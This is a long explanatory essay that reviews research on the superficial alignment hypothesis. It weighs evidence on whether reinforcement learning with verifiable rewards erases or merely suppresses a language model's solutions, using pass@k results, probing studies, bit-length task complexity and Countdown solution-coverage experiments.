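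The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on about 40,000 math problems. They also sampled four responses from each starting model for the training prompts, and found that the trained model became less likely to produce the correct ones as training went on. On the Minerva benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pass@1 rose from 11.6% to 29.4% while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The Llama model's pass@256 on the same benchmark rose slightly, from 49.3% to 50.7%.

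Pairs of checkpoints with more interference tended to have larger drops in pass@128. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the interference score tracks the probability of known correct solutions and pass@*k* depends on the same probabilities, so the two would tend to be correlated whatever the cause.

A change in how the Qwen models solve math problems is stronger evidence for this view. These models can either write code or reason in words. Reasoning in words was more accurate on the training problems, and the models gradually stopped using code during RLVR. But on Minerva, code had been more accurate, and performance fell on the problems that the models had solved with code. This loss looks like selection because both methods were available before RLVR, training favored one of them, and the models kept that preference on problems where the other worked better.

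Other cases of interference fit the defense less well. If a correct solution becomes less likely only because its gradient conflicts with another's, the loss is a side effect of training rather than something the reward favored. The defender can still say that whatever ability remains came from pretraining, but can't explain the loss of the rest as selection.

### What changes inside the model

If RLVR only selects, the model's internal workings should change less than its answers do. Two studies from 2026 tested this with different methods.

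Bangera and Gupta examined 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct from steps 200 to 2,600 of its RLVR training. They took grade-school math problems the model had solved and planted an error in an early step of the solution, such as adding 3 to a number or swapping an operator. Then they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to detect the error from the model's internal activations.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks an example with an error above one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For the added 3, the scores stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 across all 13 checkpoints, a spread about as wide as the margin of error on a single score. Scores for the other two kinds of error were similarly flat. The researchers repeated the test at all 17 layers for five of the checkpoints, and the scores stayed within noise at 16 of those layers.

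A flat line could mean that the method can't detect change. To check, the researchers trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes scored 0.93 at the final answer token but did little better than chance at the intermediate reasoning steps. So training had clearly changed the model at the point where it states its answer, but had changed the reasoning steps very little.

This fits the sharpening account, but the study found no loss. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, or three more of the 128 problems tested. The earliest checkpoint came after 200 steps of training, so the study would have missed any earlier change. It also followed only one small model on one task, grade-school arithmetic.

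*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, compared released models with the models they were trained from. In one test, the researchers used a linear approximation to predict the outputs after training from the starting model's outputs and how sensitive those were to each weight. The prediction works well only if training has stayed in a region where the outputs change almost linearly with the weights.

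The KL divergence between the real model and the approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning on math or code, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained with SFT. The internal features of the RLVR models also moved much less than those of the SFT models, by two measures of how far activation patterns had rotated or changed in strength. The team calls this *lazy training*, meaning the model adjusts how it uses its existing features and builds few new ones.

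By these measures, RLVR was more superficial than SFT, which counts against the view that the hypothesis fits imitation training but fails for reinforcement learning. But the SFT in this comparison differs from LIMA's training on a thousand examples. At least one of the SFT models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was distilled from a much stronger model. Some of the reinforcement-learning runs also started from models that had already been post-trained, so a small change during RLVR doesn't show that the final model was close to its base model.

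Unlike Bangera and Gupta, this team found losses. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on the MATH dataset, using GRPO without a KL penalty, and compared training on all solvable problems with training on only easy or only hard ones. The table gives pass@128 in percent.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
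| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy only | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard only | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a point may be noise, but the drop of about five points on Minerva is harder to dismiss. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the full set lowered pass@128 on OlympiadBench from 61.0% to 50.4%. In a separate check on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning barely changed how an update on one example affects the outputs for others, another sign of lazy training. So a model can apparently stay close to its starting point internally and still solve fewer problems.

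The closeness weakened with longer training. When the team extended training on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048, the model solved more of the problems the starting model had never solved, but it forgot easier ones and overall pass@128 fell. The linear approximation also began to break down. The defense may therefore describe short RLVR runs better than long ones.

Reinforcement learning also sometimes changes a model's internal features. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) tracked models that process both images and text across 11 checkpoints as they learned tasks such as the puzzle game Sokoban. The image encoder did not improve consistently, but the language model changed substantially. At one of its layers, the accuracy of probes for the state of the Sokoban game rose from 47.9% to 63.6%. The models seem to have learned to represent the game state more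 clearly, which is hard to describe as choosing among existing outputs.

### Stable features and stored solutions

Stable internal features are some evidence that training has suppressed a lost solution rather than erased it. If the model still represents the quantities and errors that a solution depends on, training probably hasn't overwritten everything needed to produce it. But the evidence is indirect. Bangera and Gupta acknowledge that a probe shows only that information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. A model may also keep every feature that a solution requires but no longer combine them in the right order.

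Closeness to the starting model is an even weaker guarantee, because small changes add up over a long answer. Suppose a correct solution is 1,000 tokens long and training makes each token 0.5% less likely. The model would look almost unchanged at any one token, but the whole solution would be about 150 times less likely, since 0.995 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.0067. In the earlier pass@256 example, a hundredfold drop was enough to make a solved problem unsolved.

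## The view that the hypothesis must first be made measurable

The arguments from loss and from selection both depend on whether "format" means only a style of writing or also a way of solving a problem. "Capability" is ambiguous too. If a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and post-training raises the rate to one in two, whether post-training added a capability depends on whether the base model's rare successes count as having it.

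Some researchers conclude that neither capability losses nor gains can settle whether the superficial alignment hypothesis is true until someone defines it in terms of a measurable quantity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed one in a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference: the number of bits of instructions someone has to add to a model to get a given score on a task.

### Task complexity

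In their definition, a task consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. For grade-school math, the inputs are word problems and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The *task complexity* is then

C(T_δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T

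Task complexity adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. It covers a range of inputs instead of a single string, and it allows mistakes, because reaching 90% accuracy may take far fewer bits than reaching 100%.

A program that solved word problems from nothing would have to contain everything it needed to know about English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. A program that can also read a language model's weights, θ, may be much shorter, because the model does most of the work. The length of the shortest such program is the conditional complexity, C(T_δ | θ). The information that the model contains about the task is the number of bits it saves:

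I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

The restated hypothesis is that many tasks of practical interest are complex on their own, but a relatively short program can score relatively high on them once it has a pretrained model to work with. The researchers found no principled cutoff for "short" or "high", so they report the whole curve of score against program length.

The new version no longer mentions knowledge, capabilities or formats, but it also loses the distinction between selecting a behavior and teaching one. Selecting one of 1,024 equally likely behaviors takes 10 bits, but 10 bits could also convey something new. For example, suppose a model must answer math questions written in a secret cipher that replaces each letter with another. If it can already use such keys, it needs only the key, which takes about 88 bits but is new information to the model. Adaptation with few bits is therefore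 evidence for the selection claim only when so few bits could not have taught the skill, which is a safe assumption for grade-school math but not for every task.

### How to find a short program

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. Any program that works does give an upper bound, however, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones in three ways, each taken from an existing argument for the hypothesis:

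- *Prompts.* The program contains a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, and puts them in front of every question. The weights stay the same.
- *Data.* The program contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them before it answers anything.
- *Adapters.* The program contains the trained values of a small set of extra weights and adds them to the model's layers.

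The programs store text in compressed form, using the model's own predictions. A token to which the model gives probability *q* takes about log₂(1/*q*) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text to which the model gives high probability therefore takes very few bits. Ordinary adapter weights take 16 bits each, and one variant was trained to store them less precisely.

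The researchers did not count the Python libraries that run the model, or the work of finding the program, toward complexity. In theory, switching to another programming language changes every complexity by at most a fixed constant. But some of the programs are only a few thousand bits long, and the constant could easily be larger than that, so the smallest figures are meaningful only relative to this setup.

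### What the measurements found

The team tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that code can check, such as writing only in lowercase. On GSM8K, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. The script for a prompt method takes up 3,704 bits, so if this program used a prompt, the compressed prompt was only about 650 bits long.

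In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43. Instruction following required more bits, and the models needed slightly more than 10 million (1.25 megabytes) to reach their best scores. The best short programs generally used prompts, the best medium-length ones used data, and the best long ones used adapters.

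The GSM8K result is strong evidence for the hypothesis. Half a kilobyte probably couldn't raise a model's score by more than 40 points unless the model could already do most of the math. Olmo3 32B gained another 6.2 points, reaching 78.4%, with about 1.2 million bits, which is 275 times as many.

The researchers then compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With random weights, the best score they could get from Olmo3 7B on GSM8K was 1.1%. With pretrained weights it was 67.6%, which took a program of about 5 million bits. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better, so the length needed for top performance had fallen roughly 500-fold. On IFEval, the length needed before post-training was about 25 million bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training lets much shorter programs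 reach them.

The post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks, which the paper acknowledges could partly explain the drop. The paper counts only the first stage of training as pretraining, but Olmo3 7B was trained on another 150 billion tokens in a "mid-training" stage before post-training began, and that stage may have caused some of the drop.

Post-training also raised the best scores, and SmolLM3's on GSM8K went from 58.4% to 82.8%. None of the programs the team tried brought the pretrained model up to that score. The only known way to reach it is post-training itself, and the data for that alone came to about 150 gigabytes. A much shorter program may exist, but until someone finds one, this gain is not evidence that the adaptation was superficial.

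Some of the long programs may be much longer than necessary. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only at about 50 billion bits, which is roughly the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each and so enough to contain a new model. But the math training set compresses to about 30 million bits, so a program that stored the data and repeated the training should, in principle, do about as well at less than a thousandth of the length.

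### The critics who argue from gains

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, Llama-2 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of math, coding, instruction following, and questions that require combining several facts. They found that accuracy *P* grew with the number of examples *D* as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/*b*)

If *b* were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.8. Such a law must stop holding before accuracy reaches 100%, but nothing in the range tested suggested that a small set of examples was enough.

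The researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes to separate improvements in style from improvements in reasoning. For Llama-3 8B on multi-fact questions, the total number of mistakes correlated much more closely with reasoning errors (*r*² = 0.99) than with formatting errors (0.83). On math the difference was small (0.98 versus 0.93), so the math results do little to separate style from reasoning.

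Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score belongs in the definition. A model can need little adaptation to reach 72% and a great deal to reach 90%, and their curves for Olmo3 32B show this pattern. This is a good answer to the power law, which concerns how much adaptation further improvement takes. But it gives up the idea, which many readers took from LIMA, that a small set of examples is enough. Raghavendra and colleagues had listed that as one of the hypothesis's three claims, and both groups' data count against it.

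In another experiment, the researchers tested new knowledge with questions about 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's pretraining cutoff. Before the models were given any information about the events, the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and a version fine-tuned to reason over several facts answered 32%. The fine-tuning data contained nothing from after the cutoff, so the gap must come from better use of knowledge the model already had, or from better guessing. The researchers then supplied the news, and report that the fine-tuned model was better at learning and using it.

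If fine-tuning can teach a model last year's news, not all of its knowledge comes from pretraining, but the original hypothesis was only that knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining. The restated hypothesis doesn't apply to this test, because the task isn't complex in the required sense. A list of 100 answers is a short program even without a language model.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different measure, which counts knowledge as *superficial* if a change to the model's last layer can capture it. This layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, so changing it can restyle the output but can't change how the earlier layers process the text. The researchers froze the rest of a LLaMA2 base model and trained the last layer to match the predictions of LLaMA2-chat,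 the post-trained version.

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | TruthfulQA (true and informative) | Harmful responses on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| 7B base with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| 13B base with new last layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

On average, the new layer captured 58% of the improvement in math, 78% in truthfulness, and all of it in safety. In one example, the model with the new layer set out the steps of a bakery bill correctly but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat model got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that much of alignment is superficial but that reasoning needs deeper changes.

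Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing the last layer is a poor way to find a short program. On GSM8K, this method gave Olmo3 7B a lower score than other programs of similar or shorter length. The last layer is also large, with about 131 million weights in LLaMA2 7B, or 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. They see no reason to call only this kind of change superficial.

The reply shows that the failure on reasoning doesn't refute the restated hypothesis, but it doesn't show that Chen and colleagues measured the wrong thing. They ask where in the network a change has to happen, which is closer to the original claim about formats than a count of bits is. An adaptation can be superficial by one measure and deep by the other, because a 600-bit prompt can alter the processing at every layer.

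Nathan Lambert makes the broader objection that reinforcement learning on math problems improves a base model on many other tests. The Interconnects essay calls the impact of post-training "far from 'superficial.'" In slides for a course on RLHF, Lambert calls the hypothesis the strong version of an early view that RLHF was "just style transfer", and adds: "Boooo. Look how far post-training has come!"

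Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond to Lambert and Raghavendra's team together, saying that both expect a model with the relevant knowledge to reach its best score quickly. That doesn't answer Lambert's point about improvement across many tests. Their framework allows a stronger reply, though they don't make it. In RLVR the model generates its own training examples, so a program that carried out the whole run would need only the problems, the checker and a little code. If that program is short, the run counts as a small adaptation, however much it improves the model.

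But under this reply, too many tasks may count as simple. Task complexity measures information, not computing time, so 147,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning would add nothing to a program's length. By the same reasoning, a short program that contained only the rules of chess could train a strong player from nothing through self-play, so chess would not be a complex task even without a pretrained model. Applying the restated hypothesis to tasks with an automatic checker requires knowing how complex they are without the model, which the researchers acknowledge they can't estimate.

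### Rising ability at equal pretraining loss

Recent figures from the largest developers strengthen the argument from gains. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The article is about whether AI companies should use this loss to limit the pace of development.

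The table lists the losses beside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the article.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
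| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data, so their figures are comparable only within each company. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss, and 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, which has a clearly lower loss. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports that Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

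Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5's larger size. The loss curve may be inexact because OpenAI used little held-out data.

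These figures rule out the idea that post-training has little effect on what a model can do for its users, but they don't show where the abilities came from. Kaplan writes that reinforcement learning "teaches" models to solve science problems and write code, but a benchmark score would also rise if training made the base model's rare correct answers common. Base models with equal loss can also differ in particular skills, because loss is an average over a body of text. The index shows that the post-trained model reaches a higher score, but task complexity depends on how short a program could have brought the base model to the same score, which the index doesn't measure.

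### Why a small update can do great damage

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure what post-training makes easier, and do not apply their measure to capabilities it might destroy. The analysis of losses below extends their definitions and is not one of their findings.

The restated hypothesis concerns C(T_δ | θ₀), where θ₀ is the base model's weights, so no capability loss in the post-trained weights, θ₁, can contradict it. A base model that needed long programs for most tasks of practical interest would contradict it.

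Post-training can do a lot of harm even if it adds only a few thousand bits. An instruction to set every weight in one layer to zero takes about 50 characters of code, or 400 bits. If the layer has 200 million weights at 16 bits each, that instruction erases up to 3.2 billion bits of information. A program that restores the old weights from the new ones may have to be far longer than the one that erased them.

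A different instruction of the same length could do damage that is easy to undo. If it reversed the order of all the weights in the layer, the model would produce nonsense, but another short instruction would restore it completely. We can't distinguish these cases by the length of the update, because that measures only the instruction needed to make the change, not the one needed to undo it.

### Recovery cost

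The return journey can be measured in the same units. For a task T and a target score δ, define the *recovery cost* as

R(T_δ) = C(T_δ | θ₁) − C(T_δ | θ₀)

This is the number of extra bits needed to reach the score from the post-trained model instead of the base model. It is positive if post-training increased the number of bits needed and negative if post-training reduced it. For Olmo3 7B at its best pretrained score on GSM8K, the estimated value is about 10,000 − 5,000,000, or roughly −5 million bits.

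Recovery cost also has a ceiling. One way to do a task with the post-trained model is to rebuild the base model first and then run the base model's shortest program. So

R(T_δ) ≤ K(θ₀ | θ₁) + a constant

where K(θ₀ | θ₁) is the length of the shortest program that turns the post-trained weights back into the base weights. Subtracting a stored copy of the weight difference would do it, so the ceiling is at most the compressed size of that difference. For a model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits each, the uncompressed difference takes about 112 billion bits, or 14 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss a method that stores such differences at about one bit per weight with little effect on performance. That would come to 7 billion bits, although it restores the weights only approximately.

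A program that stores the whole difference between the base and post-trained weights amounts to a saved copy of the base model, and restoring a saved copy doesn't count as recovering the ability. If the shortest program that restores the ability is nearly that long, its length is no evidence that the ability survived in the post-trained weights. A far shorter program suggests that the ability was suppressed, since it can hold little of the information needed to relearn it.

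Measuring program length could help with cases that fine-tuning tests leave open. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, for example, the questions that restored a lost ability may have taught it again. One could compress those questions and compare their compressed length with that of the shortest program that gets the same score from the original model. If the trained model needed only slightly more bits than the original, most of the ability was probably still there.

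Losses in repeated sampling look very small on this scale. When a model solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, identifying one successful attempt takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits. If *p* drops from 0.01 to 0.0001, that rises from 6.6 bits to 13.3, so recovering the loss on that problem takes less than 7 more bits, even though a user would need 100 times as many attempts. Task complexity ignores computing time, so a loss of only a few bits can still make a solution impractical to find.

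The estimates of recovery cost are also weak because both terms are upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. If researchers searched harder for short programs on one model than on the other, they could mistake the difference in effort for a capability loss, or overlook a real loss. They would need to apply the same methods with the same effort to both models.

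No published figure yet shows that post-training made a high score harder to reach. It made high scores on GSM8K and IFEval easier to reach, as expected, since the training included examples of both. To avoid that overlap, Vergara-Browne and colleagues also plotted curves for translation and for e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They report no loss on either task, but give no figures.

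Losses are more likely in abilities that post-training doesn't aim at, such as predicting how a particular person will answer a survey. The framework can also cover repeated sampling if a set of 256 answers is treated as a single output that is correct when at least one answer is. For the longest training run by Yue and colleagues, the information needed to recover the loss would be the length of the shortest program that brought the trained model's pass@256 back to the base model's level, minus the length of the program the base model needed to reach that level. If a prompt of a few hundred bits were enough, the missing solutions would only have been suppressed.

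## Whether lost solutions are still in the model

A post-trained model may stop producing a solution because it has lost the ability or because it no longer uses it. Someone who thinks the losses refute the hypothesis would expect some solutions to be unrecoverable by any prompt or sampling method. A defender who thinks post-training changed which solutions the model selects would expect it to keep most of the skills behind the lost ones. The measurable version of the hypothesis depends on how hard the lost solutions are to recover.

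The most direct evidence comes from Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, who studied a number puzzle called Countdown.

### A puzzle whose solutions can all be listed

In a Countdown problem, the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. Only a finite number of expressions use each number once, so a program can check them all. Zhou and Li counted expressions that differ only in the order of additions or multiplications as one solution. A second program, written separately, produced the same solutions for all 500 problems they checked.

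With a complete list of a problem's valid solutions, researchers can measure *solution coverage*, the share of those solutions that a model produces within a fixed number of samples. Most math benchmarks check only the final answer, so they can't show that a model which used to solve a problem in five ways now uses only one.

Zhou and Li trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown using the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO without a KL penalty. They then drew 320 samples for each of 150 held-out problems at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. All figures in the table are percentages.

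| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 7.6 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 44.1 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 37.6 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5% while coverage fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The paper's text calls this rise in pass@1 more than fiftyfold, but the figures in its table give a 5.6-fold rise. The fiftyfold figure would fit a comparison starting at step 25, when pass@1 was 0.5%.

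The researchers measured losses from step 50 because the base model rarely wrote an answer in the required format, which is also why the base model's coverage is lower than the final model's. The measured losses therefore happened during RLVR, after the model had learned the format.

Coverage also fell on the 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, from 56.4% to 28.6%. In a public GRPO run on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, pass@1 likewise rose, from 12.1% to 42.9%, while coverage fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

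### Starting a solution and completing it

Zhou and Li group solutions into families by their first number and operator, so all solutions that begin "4 ×" belong to one family. The chance of solving a problem through family *b* is then

P(solve through *b*) = P(start *b*) × P(complete *b*, once started)

If a model starts a solution from a given family on 1% of attempts and completes half of those, it solves the problem that way on 0.5% of attempts. Training could push this close to zero by lowering either the start rate or the completion rate. If only the start rate falls, the model can still complete the solution, so the loss is suppression. Erasure would have to lower the completion rate.

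To see which factor had changed, the researchers took 1,530 valid solutions written by their solver and compared the probabilities the model gave them at steps 25 and 275. The text up to the first operator became less likely by 4.50 nats per token, and the rest by 0.28 (one nat is a factor of about 2.7). More tokens come after the first operator than before it, so the smaller drop adds up. In total, the start became about 4,900 times less likely and the rest about 21 times less likely, so most but not all of the change is at the start.

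A simple model of the training explains why starts disappear. If *q* is the chance of starting family *b*, *μ* the success rate once it has started, and *μ̄* the average success rate over all starts, the push that training gives to that start is

*q* × (*μ* − *μ̄*)

When the model rarely starts a solution in a certain way, training reinforces that start only weakly, even if it works well, so a family of solutions that falls behind early has little chance to catch up. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek et al., 2025) proves a version of this for a choice among several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, GRPO ends up giving a single good answer every time. This gives defenders of the hypothesis a way to explain why equally rewarded answers vanish, which ideal reweighting can't explain.

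The same mechanism is a reason to expect suppression, because once a model stops writing a certain kind of solution, training affects how it completes such solutions only through weights they share with others.

### Unsolved in 2,048 samples, solved with a start

Two of the study's results seem to conflict. In the first, training appears to have erased solutions. Zhou and Li took 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, and drew up to 2,048 samples for each from the step-275 model. It solved none of them, though it solved all 33 comparison problems within 64 samples. At step 50, the model had solved the lost problems on 2.7% of attempts. At step 275, the 95% upper bound on their average success rate is about 0.0044%, at least 600 times lower.

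For the second result, the researchers gave the step-275 model the beginning of a solution to continue, such as "Let me try: 4 *". It produced a valid solution in the chosen family on 21.2% of attempts, up from 1.8% without a supplied start. They also found 28 families that the model had started at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given the start, the step-275 model completed these 52.9% of the time, and the step-50 model 47.5%. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the model had become worse at completing them.

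In a further experiment on 32 of the 33 lost problems, the researchers took a failed attempt by the step-275 model and added a workable start at the point where the model would try again. The model then completed a solution in the chosen family 17.6% of the time. By the definitions used here, at least some of these solutions were suppressed.

The 2,048 failures also depend on the sampling settings, because a top-p of 0.9 excludes the least likely tokens. Zhou and Li tried other settings on all 150 problems. The most successful settings raised the temperature to 2.0 and excluded only tokens less than 5% as likely as the top token. Pass@64 rose from 37.7% to 46.7%, so the model must have solved at least 70 problems, compared with 58 at the ordinary settings. The final weights could therefore solve at least 12 more problems without a hint, though the published figures don't show whether any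 of them were among the 33.

The step-275 model probably failed the 33 lost problems because its search for a solution failed, not because of formatting. It never wrote an answer to these problems that the checker could read. But across all 150 problems, 29.0% of its samples contained a readable answer and 28.5% of all samples were correct, so it seems to have written a readable answer almost only when it had found a solution.

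### Is the supplied start a hint?

One objection is that the supplied start gives away part of the answer. The solver picked it because at least one solution begins that way, so it would also help a model that doesn't contain that solution.

One of the study's controls is the rate at which blind guessing would succeed. Once the first number and operator are fixed, an average of 7.0% of the remaining ways to combine the numbers reach the target, a third of the model's 21.2%. The blind rate was 4.4% for the starts added to failed attempts, against the model's 17.6%, and 11.5% for the 28 abandoned families, against 52.9%. These comparisons somewhat overstate the model's advantage, because it can try several expressions before it answers and the blind rate allows only one.

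Another control used starts that the solver had shown to be dead ends. No solutions exist in those families, so the model was guaranteed to complete none. More usefully, it went on to find any valid solution to the lost problems 6.9% of the time after a dead end, compared with 22.7% after a workable start.

When the researchers let the model continue from its failed attempt without an added start, it found a valid solution 11.7% of the time. This is surprising because the model had failed each of these problems 2,048 times. Continuing may have given it more room to search, since ordinary samples stopped at 256 tokens. Whatever the reason, the final weights produced these solutions without any arithmetic hint.

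Vaguer hints helped little. In a separate test at step 275, the model found a solution in the chosen family 1.5% of the time when given generic encouragement to try again, 1.5% when given only the first number, and 2.3% when given a generic plan. When given a completed first calculation, it found one 21.1% of the time.

The information in the hint can't account for most of the gap. A problem with four numbers has only 16 possible starts, one for each pairing of a number and an operator, so someone without a solver who picked a start at random would hit a given workable one 1 time in 16. If the model completes 17.6% of workable starts, it should solve these problems on at least 1.1% of attempts from random starts. That is about 250 times the upper bound for ordinary sampling.

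The evidence is much weaker for solutions that the model seldom used. Zhou and Li selected the 28 abandoned families because the step-50 model had started them fairly often. In a broader set of 276 families that the late model never sampled, the late model completed only 8.7% of supplied starts. That is close to the 7.0% blind rate in the main experiment, although the two sets of families differ. On problems with four numbers, it completed 4.9%, against a blind rate of 1.3%. The model may never have been able to complete these solutions, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean they were erased. At step 50, it completed only 1.5% of the supplied starts on the four-number problems.

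Across matched starts, completion rose by 10.7 percentage points between training steps 50 and 275. Zhou and Li estimate that better completion accounts for 65.5% of the change in the chance of solving a problem, and changes in which starts the model uses account for the other 34.5%. So this RLVR run did more than change the model's starts. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that training also sharpened the model's choices at later steps in a solution, and the study doesn't rule that out.

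### Attempts to bring the solutions back

If the model could still complete many solutions, changing how people use it might be enough to recover them. Zhou and Li compared several methods on 100 of the problems, with 64 samples each. The figures are percentages.

| Change to the step-275 model | Uses step-50 weights | pass@1 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Prompt asks for a different valid method | No | 28.2 | 12.5 |
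| Different first operator forced | No | 28.6 | 10.4 |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | No | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Step-50 predictions mixed into the answer only | Yes | 26.9 | 10.5 |
| Step-50 predictions mixed into the reasoning | Yes | 27.7 | 12.4 |
| Layers 20–28 averaged with step 50 | Yes | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Half of the samples drawn from step 50 | Yes | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Asking the model for a different method raised coverage by 1.4 points, but the true effect could be zero. Forcing a new operator didn't help, perhaps because the model got an operator without a number to go with it. The researchers conclude that prompts and decoding changes don't recover the lost variety.

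That claim is too strong for temperature. In the wider test of sampling settings, the highest useful temperature raised coverage from 10.8% to 19.4%, while pass@1 fell from 28.4% to 23.8%. Coverage at step 50 was 33.7%, so this recovered more than a third of the loss using only the final weights. The drop in accuracy matters to a user, but it doesn't affect whether the solutions are still in the model.

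Another method used only the final weights but relied on the solver. The researchers spread the samples evenly over all the workable starts and kept the total token count the same. This raised coverage by 7.7 points at step 275 but didn't change it at step 50, when the model was still using a variety of starts on its own.

Temperature did much less in a second study. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of five kinds of problem, including Countdown, with a checker that identifies which solution an answer uses. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a variant of GRPO and measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. At six temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0, that chance never exceeded 1.6% on Countdown or 2.1% on any other kind of problem they could score. Drawing 32 samples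 per problem instead of 8 changed it by at most one percentage point. A model that kept rehearsing every solution it found during training reached 48.5% on Countdown.

The two studies are compatible, because a solution that appears once in 320 samples adds to coverage but barely affects the chance that two answers differ. d'Aliberti and colleagues also didn't give their models the beginnings of solutions, so the models may have been able to complete solutions that they never began. They also found little variety in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In 512 samples per problem, it found between one and four solutions on average to Python problems that have hundreds. But they didn't have its base model for comparison, so this result can't show whether post-training removed anything.

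### What recovery with old weights shows

The two largest gains in the table came from step-50 weights. When half of the samples come from the step-50 model, the extra solutions may be ones that model can still write, and the result would look the same if training had erased them all from the final model. Averaging the two sets of weights has the same problem, because the step-50 weights make up half of each averaged layer. Both methods are useful to developers who have kept their checkpoints, but neither shows whether the final weights still hold the lost solutions.

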